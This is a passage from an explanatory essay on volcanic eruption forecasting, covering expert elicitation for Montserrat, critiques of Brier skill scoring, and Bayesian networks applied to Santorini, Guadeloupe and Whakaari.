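These comparisons are more useful to an official than any single number. Keeping people out of the exclusion zone would cut the chance of at least one death about 25-fold, because the most likely flows would reach only the few people still living near its edge. It would cut the chance of ten or more deaths only about fourfold, because the rare, large explosions that could kill that many would reach well beyond the zone. Sturdy buildings and stronger roofs would help against falling ash and rock, but the only effective protection against surges of hot gas and ash was moving people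 further north.

The comparisons between the four options were also more stable than the absolute figures. The assessment had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 120 or more deaths. In February 1998 Aspinall repeated the simulation ten times with different random numbers, and the death toll with that probability ranged from 90 to 165. This spread came only from the random numbers and did not include uncertainty in the experts' judgments. The results for the four options still mostly stayed well separated.

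On 23 December officials in London were still waiting for the final risk analysis and discussing how to tell islanders the findings, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Communication RE scientific advice report* (1997). By 5 January people could read the report at Government House and the public library, and Montserrat's Emergency Department had begun printing the report's summary in instalments in the newsletter *Montserrat Today* (1998). The assessment described the risk to individuals using the verbal bands of a scale published by England's Chief Medical Officer. The yearly risk of death was "moderate" in Salem, at about 1 in 450, and "minimal" in the far north, at 1 in 200,000. Later the committee published a short summary and a full technical report within a few weeks of each meeting.

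### Explosions without precedent

In Antigua the scientists also had to consider an explosion 100 times as intense as the largest so far, in September 1996, with 250 times as much material thrown out. Montserrat had no record of an eruption on that scale. In the Caribbean, only the large volcanoes of Dominica and St Lucia had produced any in the past 30,000 years.

A base rate can still be estimated from volcanoes worldwide. Eruptions of this size happen about once in 25 years, and there are about 1,500 volcanoes. If all of them are equally likely to erupt this way, the chance is 1 in 37,500 per volcano per year, or 1 in 75,000 over six months. That figure should be raised for a volcano already in eruption, which is surely more dangerous than the average one. Many of the scientists saw reasons to lower it again. Magma was flowing freely to the surface, and 60–70% of it was crystals, whereas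 the magma in explosions of this kind is seldom more than about 35% crystals. Nobody on the panel called such an eruption impossible, since the first very large eruption of any volcano has no precedent at that volcano.

The published assessment covered explosions up to 30 times as powerful as the one in 1996. Baxter and colleagues put the six-month chance of an explosion ten times as powerful that collapsed into surges of hot gas and ash at about 1 in 500, with about 100 deaths expected. For an explosion 30 times as powerful, they estimated a chance of 1 in 2,000 and 190 deaths. A moderate dome collapse towards the inhabited west had a chance of 1 in 10 and was expected to kill five people.

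These remote events account for much of the estimated risk. Multiplying each listed scenario's probability by its expected deaths and adding the results gives about one death in six months. About a third of that total comes from explosions at least ten times as powerful as any the volcano had yet produced, whose probabilities could not be checked against any record from Montserrat. The analysts tested how much the results depended on the experts' probabilities by running the simulation with two different upper limits on them. The chance of at least one death rose from 9% to 13%, while the chance of 50 or more deaths more than tripled, from 0.3% to 1.0%.

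Officials could use such figures to compare dangers. The scientists told them that an eruption large enough to affect the north was probably less likely over the six months than a devastating regional earthquake, a danger islanders had always lived with. That comparison was a better answer to the question about the "safe" north than a more precise probability would have been.

### When an assessment expires

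The committee's probabilities were conditional on the state of the volcano at the time of the meeting. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), who both served on the committee, say in *Risk assessment case history* that an assessment is valid only until the next "significant event", after which the hazards must be judged again. For example, if the dome collapses in March, a probability given in January for the rest of the year no longer applies, even though it may have been sound when the committee gave it.

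The 1998 assessment was to be updated if activity reached a new peak, an important unexpected event occurred, or significant new information emerged, such as from monitoring. Otherwise it would lapse after six months. Events that should have prompted an update soon followed. An earthquake swarm continued beneath the volcano throughout Christmas Day 1997, and early on 26 December the dome suffered its largest collapse so far, possibly with a sideways blast, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Scientific Report 81* (1998). The flows ran through evacuated villages and killed nobody. When islanders could finally read the risk report, its probabilities dated from before that collapse.

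The next update that Aspinall plots came in April 1998, about two months before the six-month period ended. Others followed in July 1998, February 1999 and December 1999. The gaps of three to ten months suggest that the panel did not simply update on a fixed schedule. A weakness of the rule is that somebody has to decide whether an event is "significant", and Aspinall and Wadge give no threshold.

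The rule also makes forecasts hard to score, because a 12-month forecast that lapses in month three may never get a clear outcome. Aspinall lists how to define forecast questions "that can't drop dead" among his practical problems. One solution, used in the question about lava extrusion, is to ask what the *first* significant development will be, so that the event that ends the assessment also determines the forecast's outcome.

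The committee changed the rest of its method as little as possible. Aspinall and Wadge argue that a major change in concepts, models or assumptions could have shifted the calculated risk a great deal, leaving officials doubtful and the public confused. If the method and the volcano had both changed between two meetings, nobody could have told which had caused the change in calculated risk.

Keeping the method constant also repeats its errors. Donovan and colleagues found in a survey of observatory scientists that the phrasing of a question can shift the probabilities experts give. If the phrasing of the Montserrat questions lowered the answers, it would have done so at every meeting. The estimates could then have been too low throughout and still have shown correctly that the risk had fallen by half. The method was also not completely constant. The early assessments covered the next six months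 and the later ones usually a year, and Aspinall and Wadge admit that the authorities' changing needs altered how the committee framed its advice.

The committee was also separate from the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, which gave immediate advice and recommended changes in the public Hazard Level. Aspinall and Wadge call this division unusual but think it worked well, because the committee brought in independent experts with long experience. The division seems sensible, since a team that has to respond to tonight's earthquakes has little time to ask whether last year's assumptions still hold. But the committee depended on the observatory for its data, and presumably for noticing significant events. The scientists also used elicitation to make quick, traceable decisions on alert levels, so the method was not confined to the committee's slower work. By 2015 the plan was for observatory staff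 to take over more of the risk assessment.

### Testing the 83%

Aspinall and Wadge compared 110 of the committee's scenario probabilities with what actually happened. They class 75 of them as life-critical and report a positive Brier skill score for 83% of these, which they take to show that the experts outperformed an "uninformed" baseline in the overwhelming majority of cases. Aspinall's earlier counts put that share at 61 of 75, or 81%, so the 83% is a minor error. The other 35 forecasts did less well, with 23 (66%) showing positive skill. Across all 110, the figure was 84 (76%).

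The choice of baseline matters much more. Aspinall defines the reference score as o(1 − o), where o is the overall frequency of the event, taken for instance from past records. He does not give the value of o used, either there or in the later account with Wadge. It cannot have come from the outcome of each single forecast, because o would then be 0 or 1, the reference score would be zero, and calculating the skill score would mean dividing by zero.

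Perhaps "uninformed" means even odds, which gives a reference score of 0.25. Suppose the committee gives a probability of 20% to an event that does not happen. The Brier score is 0.2², or 0.04, and the skill is 1 − 0.04 / 0.25, or 0.84. This high score is weak evidence of forecasting ability, because any probability below 50% earns positive skill when the event does not happen. Most of the dangerous things a volcano might do in a given year don't happen, so someone who knew only that and answered "unlikely" every time would also get many positive scores.

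The formula works badly when an analyst applies it to one forecast at a time with a base rate as the reference, even though a base rate sounds like a tougher standard. A base-rate forecaster scores o(1 − o) on average over many occasions, but much better or much worse on any one of them. The table shows the skill of a 20% forecast against three references, taking a base rate of 10% for the second and third.

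| Reference | Event does not happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.84 | −1.56 |
| The formula o(1 − o), with o = 10% | 0.56 | −6.11 |
| A forecaster who said 10%, scored on the same outcome | −3.00 | 0.21 |

Only the last row is a fair comparison for a single forecast. Raising the probability from 10% to 20% improved the forecast if the event occurred and worsened it if it did not. The other two references give the opposite result. With either of them, the share of forecasts with positive skill may mainly reflect how many of the feared events did not occur.

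Counting positive scores also ignores their size, so a disastrous miss weighs no more than a trivial one. The 110 forecasts are not independent, because the committee met every six months and forecast a year ahead, so the same quiet half-year can count in favour of two successive forecasts. Committee members also did the scoring, which presumably included deciding whether a loosely described scenario had occurred. These problems do not show that the committee lacked skill, but the result fits a panel that knew only that most bad outcomes are rare as well as it fits one with real insight into the volcano. An outside scorer could tell which by comparing the committee's average Brier score over all 110 forecasts with that of a base-rate forecaster facing the same outcomes.

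Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios in size or intensity. The second claim is weaker than it sounds because the scenarios in the 1997 assessment already included explosions up to 30 times as powerful as any seen. The observatory did admit to being surprised in September 1996, but that was before the formal assessments began.

### Officials, critics and a long pause

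The authorities' decisions on evacuation and access mostly matched the level of risk the scientists had assessed, but Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that few if any of those decisions can be traced to a particular piece of the committee's advice. Officials acted mainly on the observatory's Hazard Level, and they never formally told the committee why they had moved a boundary. Montserrat had no agreed level of tolerable risk, and its officials did not use cost-benefit calculations or probability thresholds to decide on evacuations. They did like a chart that compared the islanders' risk of death with the risks of everyday hazards and jobs.

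When Aspinall and Wadge wrote their account, the volcano had killed nobody on Montserrat since June 1997, despite years of dangerous activity. Several later flows travelled further towards inhabited areas and could easily have injured or killed people if the authorities had not updated the access restrictions. This is good evidence that the restrictions worked, but it is impossible to say how much of the credit belongs to the elicited probabilities and how much to the observatory's daily monitoring.

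*The use of belief-based probabilistic methods in volcanology* (Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo, 2012) is a philosophical and sociological study of elicitation on Montserrat, based partly on a worldwide survey of volcanologists. Another of their papers, on how volcanologists produce knowledge and advise governments, prompted Aspinall (2012) to publish a *Comment on "Social studies of volcanology"*. The dispute was narrow. In their *Reply to comment from W.P. Aspinall*, Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo broadly agreed that Cooke's method increases objectivity and makes scientists more accountable, since others can trace their assessments, but they said only that it quantifies "at least some of the uncertainty". That qualification is fair, because pooled ranges show how unsure the members are about the listed scenarios but not which scenarios a different set of members would have listed.

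The fifth episode of dome growth ended in February 2010, but the committee was still assessing the risk in 2014. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) date the eruption to 1995–2018. Deciding that an eruption is over has proved harder than the scientists expected in 1997, when they thought it might take up to a year after visible activity stopped. In September 2014, gas was still escaping from the dome at about 600°C, and the volcano was emitting about 300 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day. The observatory said that some hazards could still occur with little or no warning (Caribbean News Service, *Soufriere Hills volcano remains a source of hazards*, 2014).

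## How earthquakes, gas and ground movement become a probability

Members of the Montserrat committee studied the latest measurements and then gave a probability for each scenario, but they didn't have to write down how they got from a change in gas output to a figure such as 34%. Volcanologists have two main ways of making that step explicit. They can use an event tree to reason forward from the signs to what may follow. Or they can use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each. They judge how probable each sign would be under each possible cause, then calculate how probable each cause is given the signs they observed.

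### Forward through an event tree

*Constructing event trees for volcanic crises* (Newhall and Hoblitt, 2002) describes event trees like Montserrat's, which run from a general event, such as unrest, to specific outcomes. The forecaster multiplies the conditional probabilities along a path. For example, in Guadeloupe in August 1976, J. Tomblin, the head of Trinidad's Seismic Research Unit, put the chance that magma was present at 0.25 and the chance of a large eruption, if magma was present, at 0.5. The probability of that path is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Early in a tree, the branches at each fork are mutually exclusive (Wright et al., 2019). If they also cover every possibility, their probabilities add up to one.

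Scientists drew up event trees eight times during the crisis at Mount Agung in Bali, according to *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)*. Each forecast covered two weeks, a period that suited the emergency managers. The team put the chance of an eruption at 50% on 20 September 2017, 70% on 23 September and 60% on 2 October, in line with changes in the rate of earthquakes. Agung erupted on 21 November, after all three forecast windows had closed. The trees record the team's conclusions but not how much more often earthquakes occur at that rate before an eruption than during unrest that dies away, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

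Warner Marzocchi and colleagues turned the event tree into a computer program called BET, which estimates the probabilities at the forks from the volcano's record and current measurements. The analysts must decide beforehand what counts as an abnormal measurement. They set two thresholds for each sign, and the degree of abnormality rises between them (Christophersen, Deligne and colleagues, 2018, *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting*). For example, if the thresholds are 10 and 50 earthquakes a day, 5 a day is normal, 30 is about half abnormal and 60 is fully abnormal.

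### Backward through a Bayesian network

At a fork in an event tree, the expert typically estimates how likely it is that magma is rising, given the earthquakes observed. For a Bayesian network, the expert estimates how likely such earthquakes would be if magma were rising, and how likely they would be if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that magma is rising. Even with event trees, Newhall and Hoblitt recommend Bayes' rule for estimating how fresh unrest changes the probability of an eruption. But a tree follows the order of events, whereas a network follows causes and can include hidden states that nobody will ever observe. Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*, compare this with medicine, where researchers can estimate the network's probabilities from records because a post-mortem may establish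 what caused the symptoms. No equivalent examination is possible for a volcano, so experts usually have to supply at least some of the probabilities.

Experts can answer the network's questions before a crisis begins, because the questions do not depend on current readings. When readings arrive, the observatory enters them and the calculation takes seconds. Answering early also protects the experts' judgments from bias. If they wait until gas rises to decide how much a rise should count, they already know which way their answer will push the forecast, and perhaps what the officials in the room hope to hear.

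In principle a panel could also prepare its forward judgments in advance, by giving a probability of eruption for every combination of signs, but there would be far too many. Three signs, each either present or absent, make eight combinations. Fifteen signs make 32,768, most of which no one has ever seen. If the panel instead judges how probable each sign is with and without an eruption, and the signs are conditionally independent, it needs only two numbers per sign, so fifteen signs need thirty numbers and a prior.

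A network can also work with missing readings. If a storm destroys the gas sensor, the calculation uses the remaining signs and can estimate what the sensor would probably have shown. Readings that show nothing unusual are also evidence, which is easy to forget in a crisis because attention goes to the instruments that are detecting activity.

### Santorini in 2012

Earthquakes increased beneath Santorini in January 2011 and the ground began to rise. A year later the British government wanted to know how likely an eruption was, because it might have to help evacuate its nationals from a small and popular island. Aspinall and Woo built a network in response, which they describe in *Santorini unrest 2011–2012* (2014). Aspinall chose the numbers "in extreme haste over a few hours", and both call them provisional.

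They began with the base rate. Eruptions since the 1570s had been about 70 years apart on average, so they put the probability of some magmatic activity during 2012 at about 2%. (One in 70 is about 1.4%, and they added 0.5% for magma that rises and then stalls.) An alternative model, which allowed for the 62 years the volcano had already been quiet, gave 0.6%. They chose the higher figure "for caution", which is understandable but mixes a preference about safety into an estimate of what the volcano will do.

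The network had four indicators: ordinary earthquakes from breaking rock, low-frequency earthquakes and tremor from moving fluids, ground uplift, and gas with a magmatic signature. With all four positive, the probability of a lava flow or dome within the year rose from 1.4% to about 77%. A stalled intrusion was twice as likely as an explosion, and neither was negligible. The last column of this table shows the results from *Santorini unrest 2011–2012* with all four indicators at their null settings.

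| Outcome during 2012 | Prior probability | After four null signs |
|---|---|---|
| No magmatic activity | 98.0% | 99.98% |
| Magma rises but stalls | 0.5% | 0.012% |
| Lava flow or dome first | 1.4% | 0.0055% |
| Explosion first | 0.1% | 0.00003% |

Prior odds of 1.4 to 98.6 became odds of 77 to 23, so the four positive signs together had a likelihood ratio of about 235. Signs that are each only moderately informative can combine to give evidence this strong, since the total is equivalent to a ratio of about four for each sign, close to the 4.2 that the satellite record gives for ground deformation.

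Small errors also multiply. If Aspinall had overstated each of the four ratios by a factor of two, the combined ratio would be sixteen times too large, and the 77% should have been about 17%. An expert working alone for an afternoon could easily be wrong by that much. If the prior probability of magmatic activity had been 0.6% instead of 2%, the 77% could have been as low as 50%.

Aspinall and Woo nevertheless conclude that it is not "feasible, or defensible" to judge the meaning of even three or four signs in one's head. Few people would guess, for example, that four signs, each only four times as likely before an eruption as otherwise, can raise the probability of an eruption from one in seventy to three in four. Writing the numbers down also lets a colleague dispute one of them, which is hard to do with an overall impression.

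### Counting one cause several times

The likelihood ratio of 235 is right only if the four signs are conditionally independent. Christophersen and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a volcano has a 5% chance of erupting in any month. Unusual earthquakes, gas changes and ground deformation each have a 50% chance of appearing if an eruption is coming and a 10% chance if none is, so each sign has a likelihood ratio of five. If the signs are conditionally independent, one raises the probability of an eruption to 21%, two raise it to 57% and three to 87%.

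Now suppose that all three signs come from rising magma. Magma always rises before an eruption, but in one out of nine of the other months it also rises and then stalls. Each sign has a 50% chance of appearing when magma is rising and a 5% chance when it is not. Each sign on its own is as strong evidence as before, because its chance of appearing in a month without an eruption is still 1/9 × 50% + 8/9 × 5% = 10%. But the three signs together are much weaker evidence of an eruption than they would be if they occurred independently.

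| Signs seen | Probability of eruption if the signs are independent | If rising magma causes all three |
|---|---|---|
| None checked yet | 5% | 5% |
| One | 21% | 21% |
| Two | 57% | 30% |
| Three | 87% | 32% |

The first sign makes it likely that magma is rising. The second and third mostly confirm this and don't indicate whether the magma will reach the surface. Multiplying the three ratios is therefore a mistake, because it treats the signs as independent evidence of an eruption when all three are signs of the same thing, rising magma. However many such signs appear, the probability of eruption cannot exceed 32%, the probability in this example if magma is rising.

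Adding the hidden state to the diagram fixes this problem. Arrows run from rising magma to each sign and to the eruption, and the signs need to be independent only for a given state of the magma. The Santorini network had no hidden state, and its arrows ran directly from the outcomes to the signs. One outcome, "no magmatic activity", covered both a quiet island and an active fault. Aspinall and Woo warned that wider stresses in the Earth's crust might explain the unrest, and that a strong local earthquake could do more harm than an eruption. Because the network treated earthquakes and uplift from a slipping fault as independent, it probably underestimated the chance of seeing both without magma, so the 77% was probably too high.

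The unrest subsided during 2012 without an eruption. That cannot show whether the 77% was a good estimate, because it applied only if all four signs were positive. It also doesn't show that the volcano was harmless. In *Forecasting magma-chamber rupture at Santorini volcano, Greece*, Browning, Drymoni and Gudmundsson (2015) estimated that pressure in the shallow magma chamber had risen by about 1.1 megapascals, enough to bring its roof close to breaking. Such work is rare because people lose interest in how likely an eruption had been once a crisis fades, as Woo (2017) observes in *Stochastic Modelling of Past Volcanic Crises*. Aspinall had produced his numbers in a hurry, and they were never put to a panel.

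### Guadeloupe in 1976, judged again

Three decades after the crisis on Guadeloupe, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues reanalysed it with a much fuller network, described in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (2014). The network had ten observable signs, five hidden conditions and one outcome, the volcano's behaviour over the next three months. Seven experts met for two days in November 2007 and answered 62 questions, giving a median and a 90% range for each. For example, they estimated the probability that the ground would deform if magma had intruded at a depth of 5 to 10 km. The organisers pooled the answers with equal weights. The team then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, so that the result reflected the experts' uncertainty.

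The observatory recorded nearly 6,000 earthquakes in August 1976, compared with the usual 15 a month. Scientists who examined the ash reported fresh volcanic glass, which would mean that new magma had reached the surface. On 15 August the prefect, the French government's representative on the island, ordered the evacuation of about 73,000 people, and the next day he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Other scientists were just as sure that no magmatic eruption was coming.

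The network's results support neither side. For 31 August, it gives a mean probability of 0.5 for no eruption in the next three months and about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption, one that brings up new magma. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evidence gave no basis for calling one scenario much more likely than another, and that the evacuation was defensible. On these figures, it was defensible if it cost less than 40% of the loss it would have prevented in a magmatic eruption. No magmatic eruption occurred, which was the more likely outcome even on the network's figures.

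The network does badly on the steam explosions that followed, in which heated groundwater blasts out old rock. The probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 leave only about 0.1 for an eruption of this kind, yet the volcano produced nine more in the next three months. It had already produced eight since 8 July, so simple extrapolation would have suggested that another was almost certain. The network could not extrapolate in this way because it uses only the signs its designers included, and they left out past explosions, an omission Hincks and colleagues acknowledge. The error matters less for the evacuation, which depended mainly on the danger from new magma.

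Signs can also be misidentified, as the glass was. The network's estimate of the probability of a magmatic eruption peaked at the end of August 1976, when a report of abundant fresh glass came in and all the other signs were positive too. Researchers later identified the glass as old material from an eruption in 1530. The likelihood ratio for a report of fresh glass depends on how often people mistake old glass for new. The 2007 panel estimated the chance of such a mistake, but scientists at the time had much less reason to suspect one, and this single report had a decisive influence on how they handled the crisis.

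Most of the signs were individually weak. Hincks and colleagues measured this with *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing a sign reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Uncertainty here means entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. H is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The mutual information is H before anyone looks for the sign minus the average value of H afterwards. In the simple example with a 5% chance of eruption, checking for one sign with a likelihood ratio of five removes only about 12% of the uncertainty, mostly because the sign is usually absent and an eruption was unlikely anyway.

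On Guadeloupe the four most informative items were all hidden conditions, such as whether magma was rising. Among the measurable signs, shallow earthquakes were the most useful. Ground tilt and sulphur dioxide contributed little, partly because the instruments of 1976 were poor. Sulphur dioxide is ambiguous even today, because a fall may mean either that the magma is running out of gas or that a blockage has trapped the gas and an explosion is near. These rankings come from the experts' own tables, so they reflect how informative the panel believed each sign to be.

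When no warning signs were present, the network gave a median chance of about 1 in 100 billion that magma would erupt in the next three months. Taken literally, that is one such eruption in 25 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. Hincks and colleagues say that the figure is not definitive. Figures this small typically come from multiplying many small numbers as though nothing could make all the signs fail together. The Soufrière volcano on nearby St Vincent erupted in 1971 and 1979 with almost no recorded earthquakes beforehand. In 1971 the nearest seismometer was 30 km away, and a gap in monitoring like that can hide several signs at once.

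The experts in 2007 also knew how the crisis had ended and admitted that they could not fully put themselves back in 1976. Knowing that there was no magmatic eruption should, if anything, have lowered their estimate of its probability. Yet Hincks and colleagues suspect that some of the probabilities are too high, particularly for a magmatic blast, and they blame the limited scope of the exercise. The 0.4 is therefore stronger evidence that the situation was uncertain than that the chance was 40% rather than, say, 20%.

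### Montserrat in 2013

Forecasters can also use a network to weigh the evidence that an eruption has ended. By October 2013 no lava had emerged at the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat for more than three and a half years, twice as long as any earlier pause. Sheldrake and colleagues assumed that it would eventually erupt again and asked ten experts, from the observatory, the advisory committee and universities, how likely the next eruption was to fall in each of four time windows. The probabilities therefore add up to one.

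| Next eruption | Before the monitoring data | After the monitoring data |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 to 5 years | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 5 to 30 years | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| After 30 years or more | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The left-hand column came from a judgment about the volcano's long-term behaviour. Volcanoes of this type can be *persistent*, spending about as long erupting as resting, or *episodic*, with rests many times longer than the eruptions. The Soufrière Hills volcano had been persistent since 1995 but episodic over the centuries before. The panel thought the persistent phase was more than twice as likely to be continuing as to have ended, mainly because the volcano was still giving off gas.

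The experts then considered current earthquakes, gas and ground movement. They linked these signs to a hidden state called "increasing reservoir eruption potential" rather than directly to an eruption. This state means that something in the shallow magma system is making an eruption more likely. Sheldrake and colleagues deliberately defined it broadly so that experts with different theories of the volcano could use the same network.

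All this evidence moved the one-year probability only from 0.38 to 0.32, a likelihood ratio of about 0.77. The change was small mainly because the experts could not tell whether the volcano was in the hidden state. They gave wide ranges for each of the three signs, and the combined probability of the hidden state was close to 50%. They expected the volcano to be in this state if an eruption was less than a year away, so their uncertainty counted slightly against an eruption that soon. It could not count heavily because more than half of them thought there would be at least a 20% chance of finding the volcano in this state even if it stayed quiet for another thirty years.

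The experts also read the same data differently. They considered continuing uplift of the ground the sign most favourable to a new eruption, and broadly agreed that inflation would mean the state was true. But some saw continuing uplift in the measurements, while others saw it levelling off. Three concluded that the state was probably true, and most of the rest were unsure.

The network's method of combining the signs also kept the answer near the middle. It took a weighted average of the probabilities the experts gave the hidden state for each sign, with more weight on the signs they were surer about, instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. If three signs each point to a 70% chance that the state is true, their average is 70%, but multiplying their ratios would give 93% if the signs were independent and the prior was 50%. Averaging avoids counting one cause three times, but it also doesn't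 raise the probability when three separate pieces of evidence agree, so it may have made the monitoring data look less informative than they were.

The members had more trouble with the long-term states. They understood "persistent" in much the same way and gave similar forecasts for it, but their forecasts for "episodic" followed no common pattern. When the organisers asked how probable the long pause with continuing gas would be if the volcano were episodic, nine of the ten gave wide ranges centred on 50%. Either they thought this was about as likely as not at such a volcano, or they were unsure what an episodic volcano does. These explanations call for different remedies, but they can't be distinguished in the network because both produce the same entry in its table.

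One expert's answers show how easily the probability of the evidence given the volcano's state can be confused with the probability of the state given the evidence. This expert gave the observed gas a probability of 50% under either state, a likelihood ratio of 1, but put the probability that the volcano was persistent, given the gas, at 85%. These answers are consistent if the expert was already 85% sure before considering the gas. Sheldrake and colleagues checked the panel's answers by converting the ratios into probabilities, which implicitly assumed that every expert started at 50%. This expert therefore looks inconsistent, but the difference may come from the prior.

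Experts could link signs that the diagram treated as independent. Those who thought the gas pointed to a new eruption tended to read the earthquakes and ground movement the same way. Two who inferred from the gas that the persistent phase was over then gave that phase a probability below 50% whichever way they assumed the eruption rate was heading. They had apparently let the gas influence an answer that was supposed to be about the eruption rate. The diagram cannot prevent this double counting, because it happens before anyone enters a number.

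At the same meeting, the organisers asked the experts directly for the probability that nothing significant would happen in the next twelve months. Their pooled answer was 67%, close to the network's 68% for no eruption. Sheldrake and colleagues find this encouraging, but the experts could have reached the figure without the network. The agreement only weakly supports either number because the same people supplied both. The network's advantage is that it shows where the uncertainty comes from, in this case how to interpret continued gas emission and the volcano's episodic behaviour. The pause was still continuing in September 2016, which is consistent with a 32% chance of an eruption in the first year.

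### Whakaari and the missing base rate

The most detailed of these networks, a pilot for the Whakaari volcano, gave the least believable probabilities. Eleven experts met for two half-days in December 2015, four years before the fatal eruption there, to fill it in. It had 30 variables, 23 of them observable signs, and needed 120 conditional probabilities. Christophersen and colleagues wanted to learn whether the method was useful and did not intend the network for operational use.

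The experts agreed well on only 22 of the 120 probabilities. On 43 others one or two people disagreed with the rest, on 17 the panel split into two groups, and on 38 the answers varied very widely. Some of the disagreement was really about the volcano, but much of it came from the wording. The experts disliked reducing a continuous measurement to "yes" or "no" and could not agree on thresholds, so the organisers let each of them choose. One person took a "high rate" of earthquakes to mean more than 5 a day and another took it to mean more than 100, so they gave different probabilities for it.

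Before anyone entered an observation, the pooled network implied a 28% chance each month of an eruption that would affect the area beyond the crater rim. Individual experts' answers implied chances from 3% to 81%. Whakaari had produced four such eruptions in the 210 months since the start of 2001, or about 2% a month. Even from 1976 to 2000, when the volcano was much more active, the rate corresponded to only 14% a month.

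Christophersen (2017), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions on White Island in the next month*, suggests that the experts found small probabilities hard to estimate. The design of the Whakaari network made this worse because nobody entered a base rate for eruptions, which was the first number entered in the Santorini network. Instead, the experts estimated how often gas-rich magma rises, how often a seal forms in the rock above it, and how often each combination leads to an eruption. The network calculated the monthly probability from those answers. If experts considering a dangerous combination of conditions put the chance of an eruption at 20% when it should be 2%, the calculation does not correct the error.

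The pilot also shows that many of the signs were redundant. One expert with answers near the middle of the panel's range started with a 6% chance of an explosive magmatic eruption in the next month. Two positive signs, frequent earthquakes and a high output of carbon dioxide, raised this to 43%. Adding hotter steam vents and large-scale swelling of the ground brought it to 63%, and with all 23 signs positive it was 66%. The other 19 signs added little because the first four had already made it nearly certain that the hidden processes were under way. For a crisis, the team would have done better with fewer signs and more time to define each one.

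A panel can catch a mistaken base rate long before a crisis by running the network with no observations and comparing the result with the volcano's record. Christophersen and colleagues made that comparison after the workshop but could not discuss the findings thoroughly with the experts.

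## When to judge again: time windows and alert levels

A probability of eruption can go out of date because its time window ends or because the volcano changes before then. The Montserrat committee treated its figures as valid until the next "significant event" but never defined the term. New Zealand's volcanologists had more definite rules and were following them when Whakaari (White Island) erupted in December 2019, killing 22 people.

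### Who calls for a new judgment

Scientists at GNS Science met at least once a week to review the monitoring data and set each volcano's alert level, usually by a vote. The level describes what the volcano is doing now. After setting it, they estimated the probability of an eruption in a separate step, which Deligne, Jolly and colleagues describe in *Evaluating life-safety risk for fieldwork on active volcanoes* (2018). A moderator emailed the team, and each member privately returned a best guess, a minimum and a maximum. The result counted only if at least eight people replied, including a geochemist, a geophysicist and a geologist. The questions were precise; one from January 2016 specified an eruption reaching beyond the rim of a named crater complex within "THIRTEEN WEEKS" and gave the end date.

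The alert level carried no probability, but the length of the window for each estimate depended on it. The default was thirteen weeks at level 1 (minor unrest), four weeks at level 2 (moderate to heightened unrest) and one week at level 3 or above (an eruption). The team judged again when the window expired, when the level changed, or when any member asked.

Deligne and colleagues list the ten judgments the team made for Whakaari in 2016. The team made six because the previous judgment had expired or was about to, four because the alert level had changed, and none because a member had asked. A thirteen-week judgment made on 18 April lasted ten days because the volcano erupted on the night of the 27th and the level rose from 1 to 3. The team also departed from its rules. Twice it lowered the level to 1 and kept using the existing probability, and twice it chose a four-week window at level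 1 instead of the default thirteen weeks.

Of these triggers, only expiry of the time window works without anyone noticing anything. A change of alert level can't be relied on instead, because the level tends to follow events. In October 2026 the agency, now called Earth Sciences New Zealand, raised Whakaari's level after the volcano had begun to emit ash (Xinhua, *New Zealand raises volcanic alert after White Island ash eruption*, 2026) and lowered it as the eruption ended (SunLive, *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends*, 2026). The scale also has no step between heightened unrest and an eruption in progress, so if a volcano at level 2 grows steadily more dangerous, the level can't rise until the volcano erupts. In that case, there will be a new judgment before the window expires only if somebody asks for one.

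### From four weeks to one day

Judgments with different windows can't be compared until someone converts them. If the probability of an eruption within Y days is p, and the chance is the same on every day, then the chance of getting through all Y days without an eruption is the daily chance of no eruption multiplied by itself Y times. This gives

p(one day) = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/Y)

The last expert judgment before the 2019 eruption gave an 8 to 14% chance of an eruption within four weeks. If the chance is the same each day, that is 0.30% a day for the lower figure (1 − 0.92^(1/28)) and 0.54% for the upper (1 − 0.86^(1/28)). Dividing by 28 gives nearly the same answers, but the shortcut fails for large probabilities. Multiplying a 50% daily chance by 28 gives 1,400%, when the chance over four weeks is actually close to 100%.

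The formula assumes a constant rate, which a panel may not expect. Scientists could give 8% for four weeks because they think only the next three days are dangerous, or because they expect the danger to build towards the end. For those first three days, the daily figure would be far too low in the first case and far too high in the second. Deligne and colleagues also assume a constant rate when they calculate the hourly risk to staff, and they warn against using the result when the chance of an eruption is rising by the hour. The calculated risk would probably be too low by the time anyone reached the volcano.

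### Whakaari, November and December 2019

Tremor and gas output at Whakaari rose in November, and on the 18th the scientists raised the alert level from 1 to 2. That day they judged the probability of an eruption, and they judged it again on 2 December. A four-week window would have run until 16 December, so either a member of the team asked for an early second judgment or the team had chosen a shorter window.

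The 8 to 14% given on 2 December was the chance of an eruption that would affect the area beyond the vent. GNS Science reported the 50th to the 84th percentile of the pooled answers, so 8% was the panel's median estimate and 14% was a deliberately cautious figure. Eruptions of roughly this kind had occurred in about 2% of months since 2001. Going from 2% to between 8 and 14% multiplies the odds by 4 to 8, so the scientists had in effect treated the unrest as evidence with a likelihood ratio in that range.

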